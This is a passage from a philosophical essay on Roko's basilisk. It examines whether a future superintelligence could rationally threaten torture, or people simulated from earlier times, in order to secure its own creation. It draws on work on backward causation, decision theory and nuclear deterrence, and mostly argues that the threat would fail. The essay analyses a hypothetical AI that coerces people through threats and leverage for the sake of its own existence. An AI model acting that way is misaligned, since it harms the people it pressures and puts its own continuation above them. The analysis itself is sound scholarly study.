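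A remote reward, like a remote penalty, has to be enormous to be effective, but an agent this powerful could presumably provide one. The argument therefore favors harm over rewards only if the agent reaches the limit of the benefits it can offer before the limit of the harm it can inflict.

Severity may also be an imperfect substitute for certainty. *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2021), a preliminary draft, finds that where rewards are on offer and nobody can opt out, changing the probability of a penalty deters people more than changing its size. For example, a person who breaks the rule may risk both a $60 fine and the loss of a $40 bonus. Raising the chance of detection by a tenth makes both losses more likely, while raising the fine by a tenth increases only the fine. This result is theoretical, and the laboratory evidence on severity is thin. Balliet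 and colleagues compared experiments in which each unit a punisher spent took one, two, three or four units from the person punished, and found no reliable difference in cooperation. However, only a handful of studies used the lowest and highest ratios, and even the harshest penalties were far milder than torment.

### Reasons that need no pain

Whether threats or rewards work better also depends on the kind of help the agent needs. Threats suit simple tasks, where whoever sets the task knows what to expect of each person. For complicated tasks, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2013), in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, predict more use of rewards, and their examples include patents and contract bonuses. A law that punished everyone who failed to compose good music would mostly punish people who could not have done so, whereas a prize for good music would not punish them. Designing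 a superintelligence is a complicated task, like composing. In Roko's version, people were asked for money, which is simpler, but the agent would still have to judge how much each person could spare.

Penalties also discourage people from taking up an activity, while rewards attract them to it, as Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest point out. In Roko's post, the agent punished only people who had known about existential risk. Anyone who expected this would have a reason to avoid learning about the subject and to keep their friends from learning about it. An expected reward would encourage them to find out more.

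Excluding people from benefits is a milder penalty that takes the agent no effort. The agent could promise to cure diseases or extend lives only for those who helped, and leave everyone else as they were. This can still be cruel, because someone left to die of a curable disease suffers, but the agent would not have to create any suffering to give people an incentive to help.

Persuasion requires even less of the agent, because it has nothing to carry out afterwards. If its existence would be good for people, that fact is already a reason to create it. The agent can't argue for its own creation before it exists, but this doesn't favor threats, because it can't announce those before it exists either. Persuasion is of little use to an agent whose goals nobody shares, though such an agent could still offer rewards.

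Companies build powerful AI systems because customers pay for them, and researchers work on them because they find the problems interesting. These motives don't depend on the later agent, so they count towards p0. A defender can object that they may produce some other superintelligence, and that Roko was worried about work the market does not pay for. This is a good objection to the view that profit will automatically produce a benevolent agent, but it does not show that threats would motivate people better than salaries.

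These alternatives affect how p0 should enter the comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent has a 30 per cent chance of existing if it offers nothing, 33 per cent if it promises rewards, and 34 per cent if it threatens torture. The threat then adds four percentage points compared with doing nothing, but only one compared with promising rewards. An agent choosing between policies would care about the gain over the best alternative, whereas arguments for the basilisk are usually based on the gain over doing nothing.

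### When would only suffering do?

For suffering to make the difference to a particular person, every gentler incentive must fall short and suffering must then be enough. Suppose that helping costs the engineer 1 unit, that the best reward the agent could give her is worth 400, and that the worst penalty short of real suffering is worth 300. Torture would be worth 1,000. Her decision depends on how likely she thinks it is that the agent will exist:

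| Her estimate | Reward with mild penalty | Reward with torture | Does torture make the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 14 | No, she helps anyway |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.14 | No, she refuses anyway |

With these invented figures, torture changes her mind only if her estimate lies between 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 700. Worse torture would widen the range. If the agent could threaten a million units of harm, it could change the mind of someone whose estimate was 1 in a million. So the defender's case is strongest if harm has no limit and reward has a low one. That may be true of how intense pain and pleasure can be, but it is less plausible for how long they can last, because an agent that can keep someone alive for a thousand years to torture them can also do so to reward them.

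Even a wide range establishes only that suffering would be *helpful*. It would be *necessary* only if p0 were zero. The people who would help only out of fear of torment would have to be indispensable, so that no volunteer, employee or curious rival could do their part, even later. The torment would also have to win their help without driving away others the agent needed. If even one capable team would build the agent for money, the suffering would be unnecessary.

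## Can the agent reach back and act on its own past?

The agent can hand out torment, rewards and milder penalties only after people have built it. Premise 3 would remove this difficulty through backward causation, by letting a punishment in 2090 help cause a donation in 2040. Many people who hear about the basilisk object that backward causation is impossible. They are probably right about the actual world, but the best-known attempts to prove it impossible fail, so it is worth asking what the agent would gain if it were possible.

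### Bilking

In 1956 the philosopher Max Black imagined that Houdini calls heads or tails a minute before somebody tosses a penny, and is right every time. His calls do not influence the tosses, and nothing earlier causes the calls. *Max Black and Backwards Causation* (Garrett, 2022) finds two arguments in Black's paper against concluding that each toss causes the call before it. First, once Houdini has called, we can decide not to toss the penny. His call then has no toss to cause it, although it is just like the calls that tosses supposedly caused. Black thought this was hard or impossible to reconcile with how we talk about causes. Second, we could learn to control how the penny lands, wait for the call, and then make the penny land the other way. If we succeed, Houdini is not always right. If something always stops us, his call is influencing the later toss, which is strange, but the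 cause still comes before the effect.

Philosophers call this procedure *bilking*, an old word for cheating that Antony Flew had introduced to the debate two years earlier. The later agent is ideally placed to try it. It starts running in 2090, finds that people have built it, and declines to punish anybody. Its creation, the supposed effect, has then happened without the punishment that was supposed to cause it. If the agent can do this, its existence does not depend on the punishment. If it tries to refrain and cannot, perhaps because its makers built the punishment into it, then their work causes the punishment, and the cause comes before the effect as usual.

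Garrett thinks both of Black's arguments fail. Events of one kind can have different causes on different occasions. For example, a lamp that one switch normally keeps on may stay on because a second switch takes over. So perhaps the toss causes Houdini's call unless someone prevents the toss, in which case the act of preventing it causes the call. Garrett admits that such a world would be bizarre, but his argument requires only that it be possible. He answers the second argument by pointing out that people who can make the coin disagree with Houdini might never do it. If they sometimes do, the tosses they leave alone could still cause the calls before them. Garrett (2024) again argues in *Backwards Causation and Max Black's Abominable Conjunction* that Black did not show backward causation to be impossible.

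Garrett's solution gives the basilisk no reason to punish, though. Applied to 2090, it implies that the agent's choice causes the earlier help whether the agent punishes or refrains. The agent comes to exist either way, so it may as well refrain.

Bilking also requires that the later event be repeatable and controllable, and that one can know beforehand whether the earlier event occurred, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel* (2013). People would create the agent only once, so nobody could run a long series of trials. Experiments therefore couldn't refute premise 3, but nobody could ever have observed the pattern that would make it believable either.

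Roache (2009), in *Bilking the bilking argument*, describes a world in which bilking has to fail. A wall divides it into two regions where causes run in opposite directions, so cricketers on one side and golfers on the other see each other's game played in reverse. Part of the wall collapses, and a sceptic from each side crosses over to disrupt what looks like backward causation. There is no more reason to call one side's direction real than the other's, so if one sceptic could succeed, the other could too. But each sceptic's success would show that the other's direction was not the real one. Roache concludes that neither can succeed and that causation in this world runs both ways. This is a good reply to Black, but it requires a whole region running in reverse, whereas the basilisk would need a single punishment in an otherwise ordinary 2090 to affect the past.

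### The dancing chief

Even if a later event could cause an earlier one, it might never make sense to act *for the sake of* something in the past. *Bringing About the Past* (Dummett, 1964) begins with a father who hears on the radio that a ship sank two hours ago, leaving few survivors, and prays that his son is among them. He is asking God, who would have known that this prayer was coming, to have saved the boy at the time, not to undo a drowning. Dummett recalls that during the bombing of London, people argued that there was no point in going to the shelter because a bomb was either going to kill you or it was not. If that is a bad argument, so is the argument that the father's prayer is either useless or unnecessary because his son has either drowned or not.

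His main example is a tribe that sends its young men on a lion hunt every second year. They travel for two days, hunt for two days, and take two days to come home. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although by the last two days they have already been brave or cowardly. Experience seems to support dancing for the full six days. An earlier chief danced for only the first four, with disastrous results, and the young men behaved badly both times illness stopped the present chief after four days.

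Dummett suggests challenging the chief to dance after the party has come home and observers have reported cowardice. If he dances and the report is true, his confidence in the dance should weaken. If he finds that he cannot move his limbs, it looks as though the cowardice prevents the dance, and trying to dance is only a way of finding out what happened. He might also dance and later discover that somebody had bribed the observers to lie. If this happened often enough, he could go on believing in the dance, but he could no longer treat such reports as evidence independent of his decision to dance.

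Dummett concludes that nobody can hold on to all three of the following beliefs:

- The act makes the earlier event more likely.
- The act is in one's power.
- One can find out whether the event happened independently of whether one intends to act.

Most people would give up one of the first two. Dummett knew of no argument that would force someone to do so if they preferred to give up the third.

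The later agent cannot give up the third belief, at least about its own existence. It may doubt its records, but it can hardly doubt that it exists, and it knows this before deciding whether to punish anybody. Punishing people in order to have come into existence is like dancing after the hunters have returned in triumph, and punishing an engineer so that she will have helped is like dancing after a report of cowardice. An agent that torments her for refusing must already be confident that she refused, so it can see that the torment comes too late to prevent the refusal.

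Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, agrees that bringing about the past is conceptually no worse than bringing about the future, but denies that the person acting has to be ignorant of the outcome. This denial has some merit, since a time traveller who remembers arriving in 1955 knows that she arrived, yet her arrival still depends on her boarding the machine in 1985. Perhaps the later agent could likewise know that it exists and still help to cause its existence by punishing. But a time machine connects the traveller's two events, and the agent would need some comparable reason to think that its punishments, rather than salaries or curiosity, had motivated its makers. It can infer from its existence only that there were sufficient causes, not that punishment was among them.

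### Affecting the past without changing it

In the most influential defence of time travel, *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) argued that people could affect the past but not change it. His example is Tim, who hates his grandfather and travels back to 1920 to kill him. In 1921, Tim lies in wait with a rifle. His grandfather died in bed in 1957, so Tim will fail. An ordinary cause is enough to stop him. A noise may distract him, or he may lose his nerve.

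Lewis held that whether Tim *can* kill Grandfather depends on which facts one takes into account. Lewis could speak Finnish in the sense that he had a human larynx, which an ape lacks, but not in the sense that he had learned the language. Similarly, Tim can kill Grandfather given his rifle and his aim, but not given that Grandfather survived. Wasserman (2026), in an anniversary review that borrows Lewis's title, *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, thinks Tim cannot do it in the sense that matters when people decide what to do, since he would fail however hard he tried. On either view, nobody alters what happened in 1921, though Tim can be among its causes.

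In a single history of this kind, the later agent does not need to protect its own origin. The fact that it came to exist is as fixed as Grandfather's death in 1957, so it would not disappear if it spared everyone.

### A machine that sends its own blueprint

An agent that cannot change the past might still have helped to cause its own creation. Suppose that in 2040 a file appears on a laboratory's computer. The engineers spend twenty years following the instructions in it, and in 2060 they switch on the later agent. The agent keeps the file, and in 2090 sends it back to 2040:

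file arrives (2040) → engineers build the agent (2060) → agent sends the file (2090) → file arrives (2040)

Each event has a cause somewhere else on the loop. The engineers could build the agent because they had the file, and they had the file because the agent sent it, but nobody ever worked out the design.

Lewis considered a time traveller who learns how to build his machine from his older self, and asked where the information came from in the first place. "There is simply no answer", he wrote. He found this strange but not impossible, since almost everyone already accepts that something is uncaused, such as God, the Big Bang or the decay of a tritium atom. Wasserman adds that "in the first place" is ambiguous. It can refer to calendar time, in which the file first appears in 2040 and has a cause, because the agent sent it. It can also refer to the file's own journey round the loop, which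 has no first moment and so nothing that needs a first cause.

Wasserman also distinguishes loops of information from loops of objects. If the agent sent back the same printed pages that the engineers had used, any coffee stains they had picked up would have to disappear on the way. A file avoids this problem, but its contents must still be the same when it is sent as when it arrived. If the engineers corrected one mistake and stored only the corrected version, the agent would send back a different file from the one that arrived, which is a contradiction. This requirement rules out many files, but it doesn't determine which one arrives. A cookery book could go round the same loop, and it is equally consistent that in 2040 no file arrives and nobody builds anything.

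So the loop explains each of its parts, but not why there is an agent at all. The agent cannot choose the loop over the empty history, because it exists only if the loop does. It is also unclear what p0 and p1, the agent's chances of existing without and with a policy of punishment, would mean here. The philosopher D. H. Mellor argued that in causal loops the chances of events would differ from how often the events happen, although other philosophers deny that this makes loops impossible.

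Punishment could have a place in such a loop. Suppose the agent sends back a film of refusers in torment, and the film frightens the people of 2040 into building the agent. The punishment is then a cause of the agent's existence, and premise 3 is true. However, a faked film would frighten them just as much without hurting anyone. The agent could also use the same channel to send the blueprint, a cure for cancer, or enough stock prices to pay for the laboratory. If it can operate machinery in 2040, it can help its makers build it or assemble itself.

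Punishment could be indispensable only if nothing but pain could reach the past, and even then mild pain would be enough. For example, hurting someone in 2090 might make their younger self feel a twinge in 2040. The agent could then send a message in binary, using a pinprick for one and a pause for zero. At one bit per second, a one-megabyte design (eight million bits) would take about three months to send. That would be unpleasant for the person, but far less than torment.

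### Three models of history

The loop occurs in a world with one fixed history. Some writers prefer models in which history branches or a traveller can change the past, and these give the agent different powers.

| Model | Can the agent secure its own existence? | What would punishment add? |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed history | No, though it can be among the causes of its creation | Nothing, unless news of it travels back, and then a blueprint would do more |
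| Branching histories | No, though it can get a similar agent built on another branch | Nothing on its home branch; elsewhere, only fear that a message could produce |
| An alterable past | Only in part: it can bring its creation forward, but it must exist first | Little, since the agent can give direct help |

Lewis described a branching version of Tim's story. On one branch, Tim is absent from 1921, Grandfather lives, and Tim is eventually born. On the other, Tim arrives in 1920 and kills Grandfather. Tim has not changed the past, because both versions of 1921 exist. A later agent in such a world might begin on a branch where people built it in 2090 without any visitors from the future. If it sent its blueprint to 2040, it would start a new branch on which engineers might build an agent by 2060. This could be worthwhile for an agent that wanted more agents like itself. But it would not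 make the original agent more likely to have existed, and tormenting the people who refused on the original branch would not affect 2040 on either branch.

An alterable past needs something like a second dimension of time, so that the year 2040 can be one way at first and another way later in that second dimension. Philosophers disagree about whether this would count as changing the past. G. C. Goddu and Peter van Inwagen argue that it would, at least in particular models, while Nicholas Smith argues that a time traveller would only be avoiding the original past and visiting a different version of it.

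If Goddu and van Inwagen are right, this model suits the agent best. Suppose that in the first version of history people build the agent in 2090. It sends its blueprint back to 2040, and in the second version they build it in 2060. At 150,000 deaths a day, more than 1.6 billion people would die in those thirty years, so an agent that could prevent those deaths would have a powerful motive to intervene. But in the first version people built the agent without its help, so p0 was not zero. And if the intervention persuades the engineer who refused in the first version, there is no refusal to punish in the second.

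### What physics allows

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, allows matter to curve space and time together. In 1949 Kurt Gödel found a solution of its equations that contains *closed timelike curves*, paths along which an object could travel and return to the place and moment it started from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Time Machines*, this is not backward causation in the usual sense, because each step along the curve still runs from earlier to later. Under the self-consistency principle, which physicists associate with Igor Novikov, events on such a curve must be consistent with one another all the way round, as in Lewis's fixed history. John Wheeler and Richard Feynman argued in 1949 that the continuity of nature allows influences on the past without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel and Modern Physics*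 gives a general argument of this kind that consistent solutions exist and that, in some cases, the curves impose no extra constraints.

Stephen Hawking conjectured in 1992 that the laws of physics prevent closed timelike curves from appearing, and Visser's *The quantum physics of chronology protection* (2002) surveyed the state of this *chronology protection conjecture*. Physicists have proved several theorems against time machines under plausible assumptions, but the 2010 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Machines* (2004) judged none of them conclusive. Smeenk and Wüthrich argue in *Time Travel and Time Machines* that the paradoxes do not make time travel logically or metaphysically impossible, and according to the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article, philosophers increasingly agree. Whether a device could create such curves is a separate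 question for physics, and no one has built one. Under the existing proposals, a traveller also cannot reach any time before the curve began, so if the later agent built its time machine in 2090, it could not get back to 2040.

### Simulating the earlier people

Some versions of the basilisk use simulation instead of time travel. Once the agent exists, it reconstructs the earlier people in software, including their memories, and places them in a copy of 2040 where they have yet to make the choice. It then torments those who refuse. If simulated people can have experiences like ours, which is disputed, an engineer in 2040 cannot tell from her own experience whether she is the original or a reconstruction.

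This uncertainty can give her an ordinary causal reason to help. If she is a simulation, the punishment lies in her future and her refusal would cause it. Suppose she would lose 1 unit of utility by helping and 10,000 by being tormented. If she thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that she is a simulation run by such an agent, her expected loss from refusing is 10, so under causal decision theory she should help. If she thinks the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is 0.1 and she should refuse.

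The probability that she is a simulation depends partly on how she weighs the possibilities. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the agent will exist and run 999 simulations of her. If she holds that chance fixed, the probability is just under one in 1,000. If she instead gives more weight to possibilities that contain more people in her position, it rises to about one half. Philosophers have not settled which method is correct. The second has the awkward result that anyone can turn a tiny probability into a near-certainty by imagining more simulations. Both methods also start from a guess about what the agent would do, and no evidence supports any particular guess.

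Whatever she decides, the punishment doesn't change the agent's past. A simulated engineer who helps builds nothing the agent needs, because the agent already exists and is running the simulation. The original engineer's help does matter, but no simulation can hurt her. If she helps, she does so because she suspects in 2040 that she might be a simulation, and she has that suspicion whether or not the agent starts the program fifty years later. The agent could delete the program without running it and lose none of her help. So this version can give the earlier people a causal reason to comply without giving the agent a causal reason to punish them.

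### Prediction without a signal

Roko's post suggested that donors would foresee what a superintelligence would do and that this foresight would influence them, without anything travelling back in time. Their beliefs about the superintelligence came from things that already existed in 2010, such as theories of rational choice and discussions on a website. Showing that no signal can travel into the past therefore answers premise 3 but not premise 5, which requires no signal.

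Dummett came close to premise 5 when discussing the praying father. He wrote that if human beings could have foreknowledge, someone might do something so that another person would have known it was coming and been influenced by that knowledge. He did not pursue the idea.

People often act on more ordinary predictions. They buy candles on Thursday because they expect a storm on Friday, and the storm does not act backward in time to cause the purchase. Unlike a storm, however, the later agent could decide, once people had built it, not to carry out the punishment.

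## Would the agent gain anything by punishing once it exists?

By the time the later agent can punish anyone, it already exists, which is what the threat was meant to achieve. Existing is worth V to the agent and punishing uses resources worth C, so it has V if it refrains and V − C if it punishes. Punishing therefore leaves it worse off, however small C is. LessWrong commenters raised this objection to Roko's argument, and it is still the most common one. It contradicts premise 4, which claims that the agent gains something by following through.

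In a 2014 Reddit comment, Yudkowsky said the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk is that the agent would gain nothing by punishing people once it exists. He derived this objection from causal decision theory. A punishment in 2090 cannot physically cause a donation in 2040, so it only uses up resources. He added that causal decision theory has rivals, most of which call the objection into question.

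For a callous agent with vast resources, even a slight benefit would be reason enough to punish. So it matters whether the agent has anything left to gain once it exists and, if it doesn't, whether an earlier commitment could still make punishing rational.

### A game in two stages

A small game shows why the order of events matters so much. The earlier people choose first, and if they refuse to help, the agent then chooses whether to punish them. The payoffs are invented:

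| Outcome | Earlier people | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| They help | −2 | 10 |
| They refuse, and the agent does not punish | 0 | 6 |
| They refuse, and the agent punishes | −20 | 5 |

The agent exists in all three outcomes, but it benefits from help because help brings it into existence sooner. C is 1, the difference between 6 and 5.

Game theorists solve such a game by *backward induction*, working out the last choice first. If people have refused, the agent gets 6 by sparing them and 5 by punishing them, so it spares them. The earlier people can predict this, so the threat of −20 has no effect on them. They choose between −2 for helping and 0 for refusing, and they refuse.

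If the people refused to help, the agent would abandon any plan to punish them, since it prefers 6 to 5. A defender might reply that the people's plan to help and the agent's plan to punish refusal form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing only its own plan. The people would lose 18 by refusing, and the agent loses nothing by planning to punish as long as nobody refuses. But the economist Reinhard Selten argued that an equilibrium is unreasonable if it depends, as this one does, on a plan that a player would abandon when the time came to act on it.

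The result changes if the agent is committed to punishing in advance, for example by a device that makes it impossible to spare anyone who refuses. People then have to choose between −2 for helping and −20 for refusing, so they help. The agent gets 10 instead of 6 and never has to punish anyone. Kavka (1978) recalls in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* that Schelling and other theorists of conflict had noticed that having fewer options can be an advantage to someone trying to deter others.

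The device does not have to be perfect. Refusing lowers the people's expected payoff by 20 times the probability they give to the device working, so any probability above one in ten is enough to make them help. Even if some people refuse regardless and the agent has to punish them, its average payoff stays above 6 as long as they make up less than four in five.

In ordinary extortion, the person making the threat moves first. A kidnapper can hire a ruthless accomplice and tell the family about him before they decide whether to pay. The later agent can act only after everyone else has, so committing itself in 2090 to punish would only take away the option of not punishing, which it prefers by then.

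The agent gains if earlier people believe it will punish, whether or not the belief is true. If they all believe it, they all help and there is nobody to punish. If some refuse anyway, punishing them brings the agent no more help.

### Who is left to punish?

The agent can punish people for refusing to help create it only if it came to exist without their help. Suppose a project to build the agent needs 1,000 donors and asks 1,200 people. If 300 refuse, the project fails and there is no agent to punish them. If 100 refuse, the project succeeds and the agent can punish them, but it didn't need their money.

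Oddly, the threat of punishment gives no reason to help to anyone whose help is essential. Suppose only one engineer knows how to finish the design, and nobody will ever rediscover it. If she refuses, the agent never exists, and the game ends before the second stage, in which it could punish her. No penalty, however terrible, gives her a reason to help. The same is true of the earlier people as a group, since if all of them refuse and nobody takes their place, the agent never exists to punish any of them.

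The threat could still have worked. The donors who gave may have given out of fear, even though the project did not need those who refused. A defender can also make the weaker claim that each person's help only makes the agent more likely to exist, or brings it about sooner. Suppose the agent has a 31 per cent chance of existing if the engineer helps and a 30 per cent chance if she does not. Her help then makes a small difference, and the agent may still exist to punish her if she refuses. Using the payoffs from the game, she loses 2 by helping. If she believes the threat, refusing gives her a 30 per cent chance of losing 20, an expected loss of 6, so she should help.

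Even in this version, the threat is weakest against the people whose help the agent most needs. The engineer's expected loss from refusing depends on how likely the agent is to exist without her. If that chance is only 5 per cent, her expected loss is only 1, and she should refuse. A harsher penalty can raise the expected loss enough to change her decision, unless the chance is zero.

The weaker version explains who would be left to punish, but it doesn't answer the objection that the agent gains nothing by punishing them. If the engineer's refusal delayed the agent from 2060 to 2090, punishing her afterwards can't recover those thirty years. If her refusal made the agent less likely to exist, the agent came to exist anyway, and hurting her doesn't change how likely that was.

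### Is it rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

Philosophers had argued about the same problem in nuclear deterrence long before Roko. Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, since spies would probably discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on. He calls such intentions "self-stultifying" because, when they work, they prevent the situation in which they would be acted on.

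He also argues that a rational and morally good person could not form this intention, because such a person cannot intend to do something while recognising conclusive reasons not to do it. Even a determined pledge would not be enough, so the defender would have to hand control to someone eager to punish or to a machine that retaliates automatically, or try to become a worse person who would be willing to retaliate. The last option leads Kavka to the paradox that a good person might have a duty to corrupt himself.

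In 1983 Kavka devised the *toxin puzzle*, which raises a similar difficulty without the moral complications. A rich eccentric offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He is very good at detecting intentions and pays for the intention alone, so whether you get the money is settled before it is time to drink. Kavka thought a rational person would have no reason to drink, would know this in advance, and so could not form the intention.

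Once it exists, the agent resembles someone in the toxin puzzle who already has the million in the bank but hasn't yet drunk the toxin. Punishing people would not help the agent secure its existence, just as drinking the toxin would not help that person get the money.

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that a rational person would drink the toxin. In 1984 he defended retaliation on the same grounds, arguing that if it was rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, it is rational to retaliate when deterrence fails. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he imagines that you could convince the eccentric offering the million dollars by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. Most people would agree that the money is worth a bad night and a day's illness. But it would be better still to decide to drink, then drink,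 and avoid the bad night. Gauthier thought there was something wrong with a conception of rationality that forces rational people to outwit themselves to get what they want.

David Lewis agreed with Kavka. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), he judges forming the intention to retaliate separately from carrying it out. Forming the intention may be right because it prevents an attack, but retaliating later would still be wrong because it would only do further, useless harm. It is consistent to approve of the first act and condemn the second, even though the first may cause the second.

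Lewis also considers a reply on Gauthier's behalf. Perhaps nobody can give themselves an intention without also giving themselves a desire to fulfil it. Fulfilling the intention would then be rational because it satisfies that desire. Lewis answers that this is rational only in a minimal sense. If the new desire does not fit with everything else the person wants, acting on it does not serve their desires as a whole.

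Derek Parfit tried to show that Gauthier's view had absurd results. In an example from the 1980s, you and Parfit are on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. You have become a *threat-fulfiller*, someone who carries out threats even when doing so is worse for you, and you keep threatening to blow you both up unless he obeys. This disposition could benefit you greatly by making him your slave. His only defence is to become someone who always ignores threats. He reasonably does so, but in a momentary lapse you demand a coconut and threaten to explode the bomb. If it is always rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire, he should refuse, even though he knows you will kill you both.

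Gauthier once accepted this conclusion, but later decided that people need not keep a disposition once they learn that acquiring it made their lives go worse. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) replies with a changed story in which the habit of ignoring threats had saved the person's life some years earlier. Acquiring the habit has then made that person's life go better on the whole, but this is still no reason to die for a coconut today.

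Another of Parfit's examples, which he credits to Schelling, separates the disposition from the act even more clearly. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, knows what it does, and realises that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational. But while it lasts, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The burning isn't needed to convince the robber, who already knows the man is insane. Parfit finds it hard to believe that burning the manuscripts is rational merely because it results from a useful state of mind. A punishment in 2090 would also achieve nothing, even if the disposition behind it had once been useful.

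### Gauthier changes his mind

By 1994 Gauthier had concluded that promises and threats differ in a way he had overlooked in his earlier defence of deterrence. His new test was whether a person who keeps a commitment ends up better off than if they had never made it. A promise can pass this test. Suppose a farmer promises to help harvest a neighbour's crops if the neighbour first helps with his. Returning the help is a nuisance, but he is still better off than if he had promised nothing and harvested alone. A threat that has failed normally does not pass, because the person who made it did not get what they wanted and carrying it out makes them worse off still.

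In the two-stage game, the agent gets 5 if it punishes a refusal, although it would have got 6 if it had never made a threat. If it had instead promised a helper a reward that lowers its own payoff by 3, it would get 7 after keeping the promise, which is more than the 6 it would have got without help. On Gauthier's revised view, it is rational to keep the promise and irrational to carry out the threat.

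Gauthier makes an exception for policies that cover many threats. A firm may punish competitors who cut their prices, even when a particular act of retaliation loses money, because the policy as a whole leaves it better off. A defender of the basilisk can use this exception. Suppose the agent plays the game with 100 people at once, and 90 of them help because of its policy while 10 refuse. If the payoffs add up, it gets 950 after punishing the 10, compared with 600 if it had no policy and everyone refused. Gauthier rules out "apocalyptic" threats, which would harm the threatener more than the whole policy could benefit it, but a very powerful agent could punish people with too little loss to itself for that restriction to apply.

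This is probably the best case for following through that does not depend on a new decision theory, but it assumes that the agent had the policy when the 90 people helped. Gauthier's rule restricts people to actions that fit their own earlier commitments. He thinks someone who has made no earlier commitment should do whatever will make their life go best from then on. An agent that has just begun to exist has no earlier commitments. The firm announced its policy to competitors who could watch it, whereas the agent did not yet exist and had no policy or competitors. Even a reader who agrees with Gauthier about the toxin therefore needs a further reason to treat the agent as already committed.

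MacIntosh (2022) rejects Gauthier's compromise. He argues that a consistent theory can count both forming and fulfilling such an intention as rational only if it is rational to change one's aim first. Someone who wants to deter an attack would have to start valuing retaliation for its own sake. Many philosophers would call this bad faith, though MacIntosh thinks their view leads to contradictions. If he is right, the agent could rationally come to want punishment, but only while wanting it would still do some good. By 2090 the change would come too late to get the agent built.

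Lewis concluded that the paradox had little to do with real nuclear weapons. A commander whose country had just been attacked would not know how much of it was left, or whether a counterattack might stop the war, so he could never be sure that vengeance was the only reason left to retaliate. The later agent does not have this uncertainty, because it knows that it exists and that the choices it wanted to influence are in the past. Its situation is therefore closer to the pure philosophical case than any government's has been.

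### When the makers build the punishment in

An agent could still punish people for ordinary causal reasons. One such reason is that its makers, who exist before it does, commit it to punishing. Imagine that in 2040 a group announces that it is building a superintelligence and has programmed it to torment everyone who does not contribute. The group publishes the code so that people can check. Some of them are frightened and send money, the group finishes the machine, and the machine torments those who did not contribute. This story does not require backward causation or an unusual decision theory. The machine is the second kind of retaliator on Kavka's list.

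In this case the threat may help bring the agent into existence, and it could even be necessary if the group had no other source of money. But the announcement and the code bring in the money, and the suffering comes afterwards. The makers could delete the punishment routine the night before they switch the machine on, and the agent would still exist. They face the same temptation as the agent in the second stage of the game. If the donors had known that the makers expected to give in to it, the threat would have failed. So the makers might have to lock the routine in place to make the threat convincing, and the suffering would then follow.

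It may be hard to build a punishment routine that a near-omnipotent agent cannot remove. If the agent can rewrite itself and gains nothing by punishing people, it has a reason to delete the routine. A simple machine can be relied on to carry out a punishment partly because it cannot reconsider.

The makers' threat also has to be public to be useful to them, so nobody has to deduce it from decision theory. People who learn of it can respond as they would to any other extortion, for example by calling the police. Some makers might build in the punishment because they had heard the basilisk argument and feared what would happen to them if they didn't. Their fear would then create the danger, which they could avoid by leaving the punishment out.

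### When the agent wants to punish

The no-gain objection assumes that punishment is a net loss for the agent. But the agent might value punishment for its own sake, as a *final goal*. It might enjoy cruelty or believe that people who refused to help deserve to suffer. Kavka's "vengeful agent", for example, wants to punish serious wrongdoers however much this harms others.

Suppose the satisfaction of punishing is worth 2 to the agent, which raises its payoff for punishing from 5 to 7. It now prefers punishing refusers to sparing them. If the earlier people know this, they choose between −2 for helping and −20 for refusing, so they help. The threat works without any commitment because the agent wants to carry it out anyway.

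However, the earlier people have to know what the agent will want, and they are the ones who will build it. If they can tell that a design would produce a vengeful agent, they have an excellent reason to choose another design, and if they can't tell, its vengefulness doesn't influence them. The prospect of punishment gives them a reason to help build the vengeful agent only if they fear that somebody else will build it and think that person is likely to succeed without them, since otherwise they could safely refuse.

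This agent causes suffering only for its own satisfaction, not to secure its existence. The prediction that it would be cruel may have helped bring it into existence, but it would punish refusers even if nobody had made that prediction, or if the prediction had made people less willing to build it.

### When somebody is still watching

People who carry out a threat at a loss are often trying to deter future opponents. A landlord who spends $5,000 suing over a $1,000 debt may want to make sure his other tenants pay. The later agent might likewise torment those who refused in 2040 as a warning to people or machines that could oppose it in 2090.

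In Selten's *chain-store game*, published in 1978, a chain has a store in each of twenty towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain earns 5 if the rival stays out, 2 if it shares the market peacefully, and nothing if it starts a price war. A price war is therefore worthwhile only if it scares off later rivals. In the twentieth town there are none left to scare, so the chain shares the market. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would not deter the last rival, and the chain has no reason to start one there either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights. Selten found the logic correct but did not think a sensible manager would follow it.

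The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson offered an explanation in 1982. If rivals think there is even a small chance that the chain likes price wars, an ordinary chain can gain by fighting early, because this keeps them unsure which kind of chain they face. It stops fighting near the last town, when it has less future business to protect. So an agent that follows causal decision theory could rationally punish people for something that is over, provided that enough opponents remain who might learn from it.

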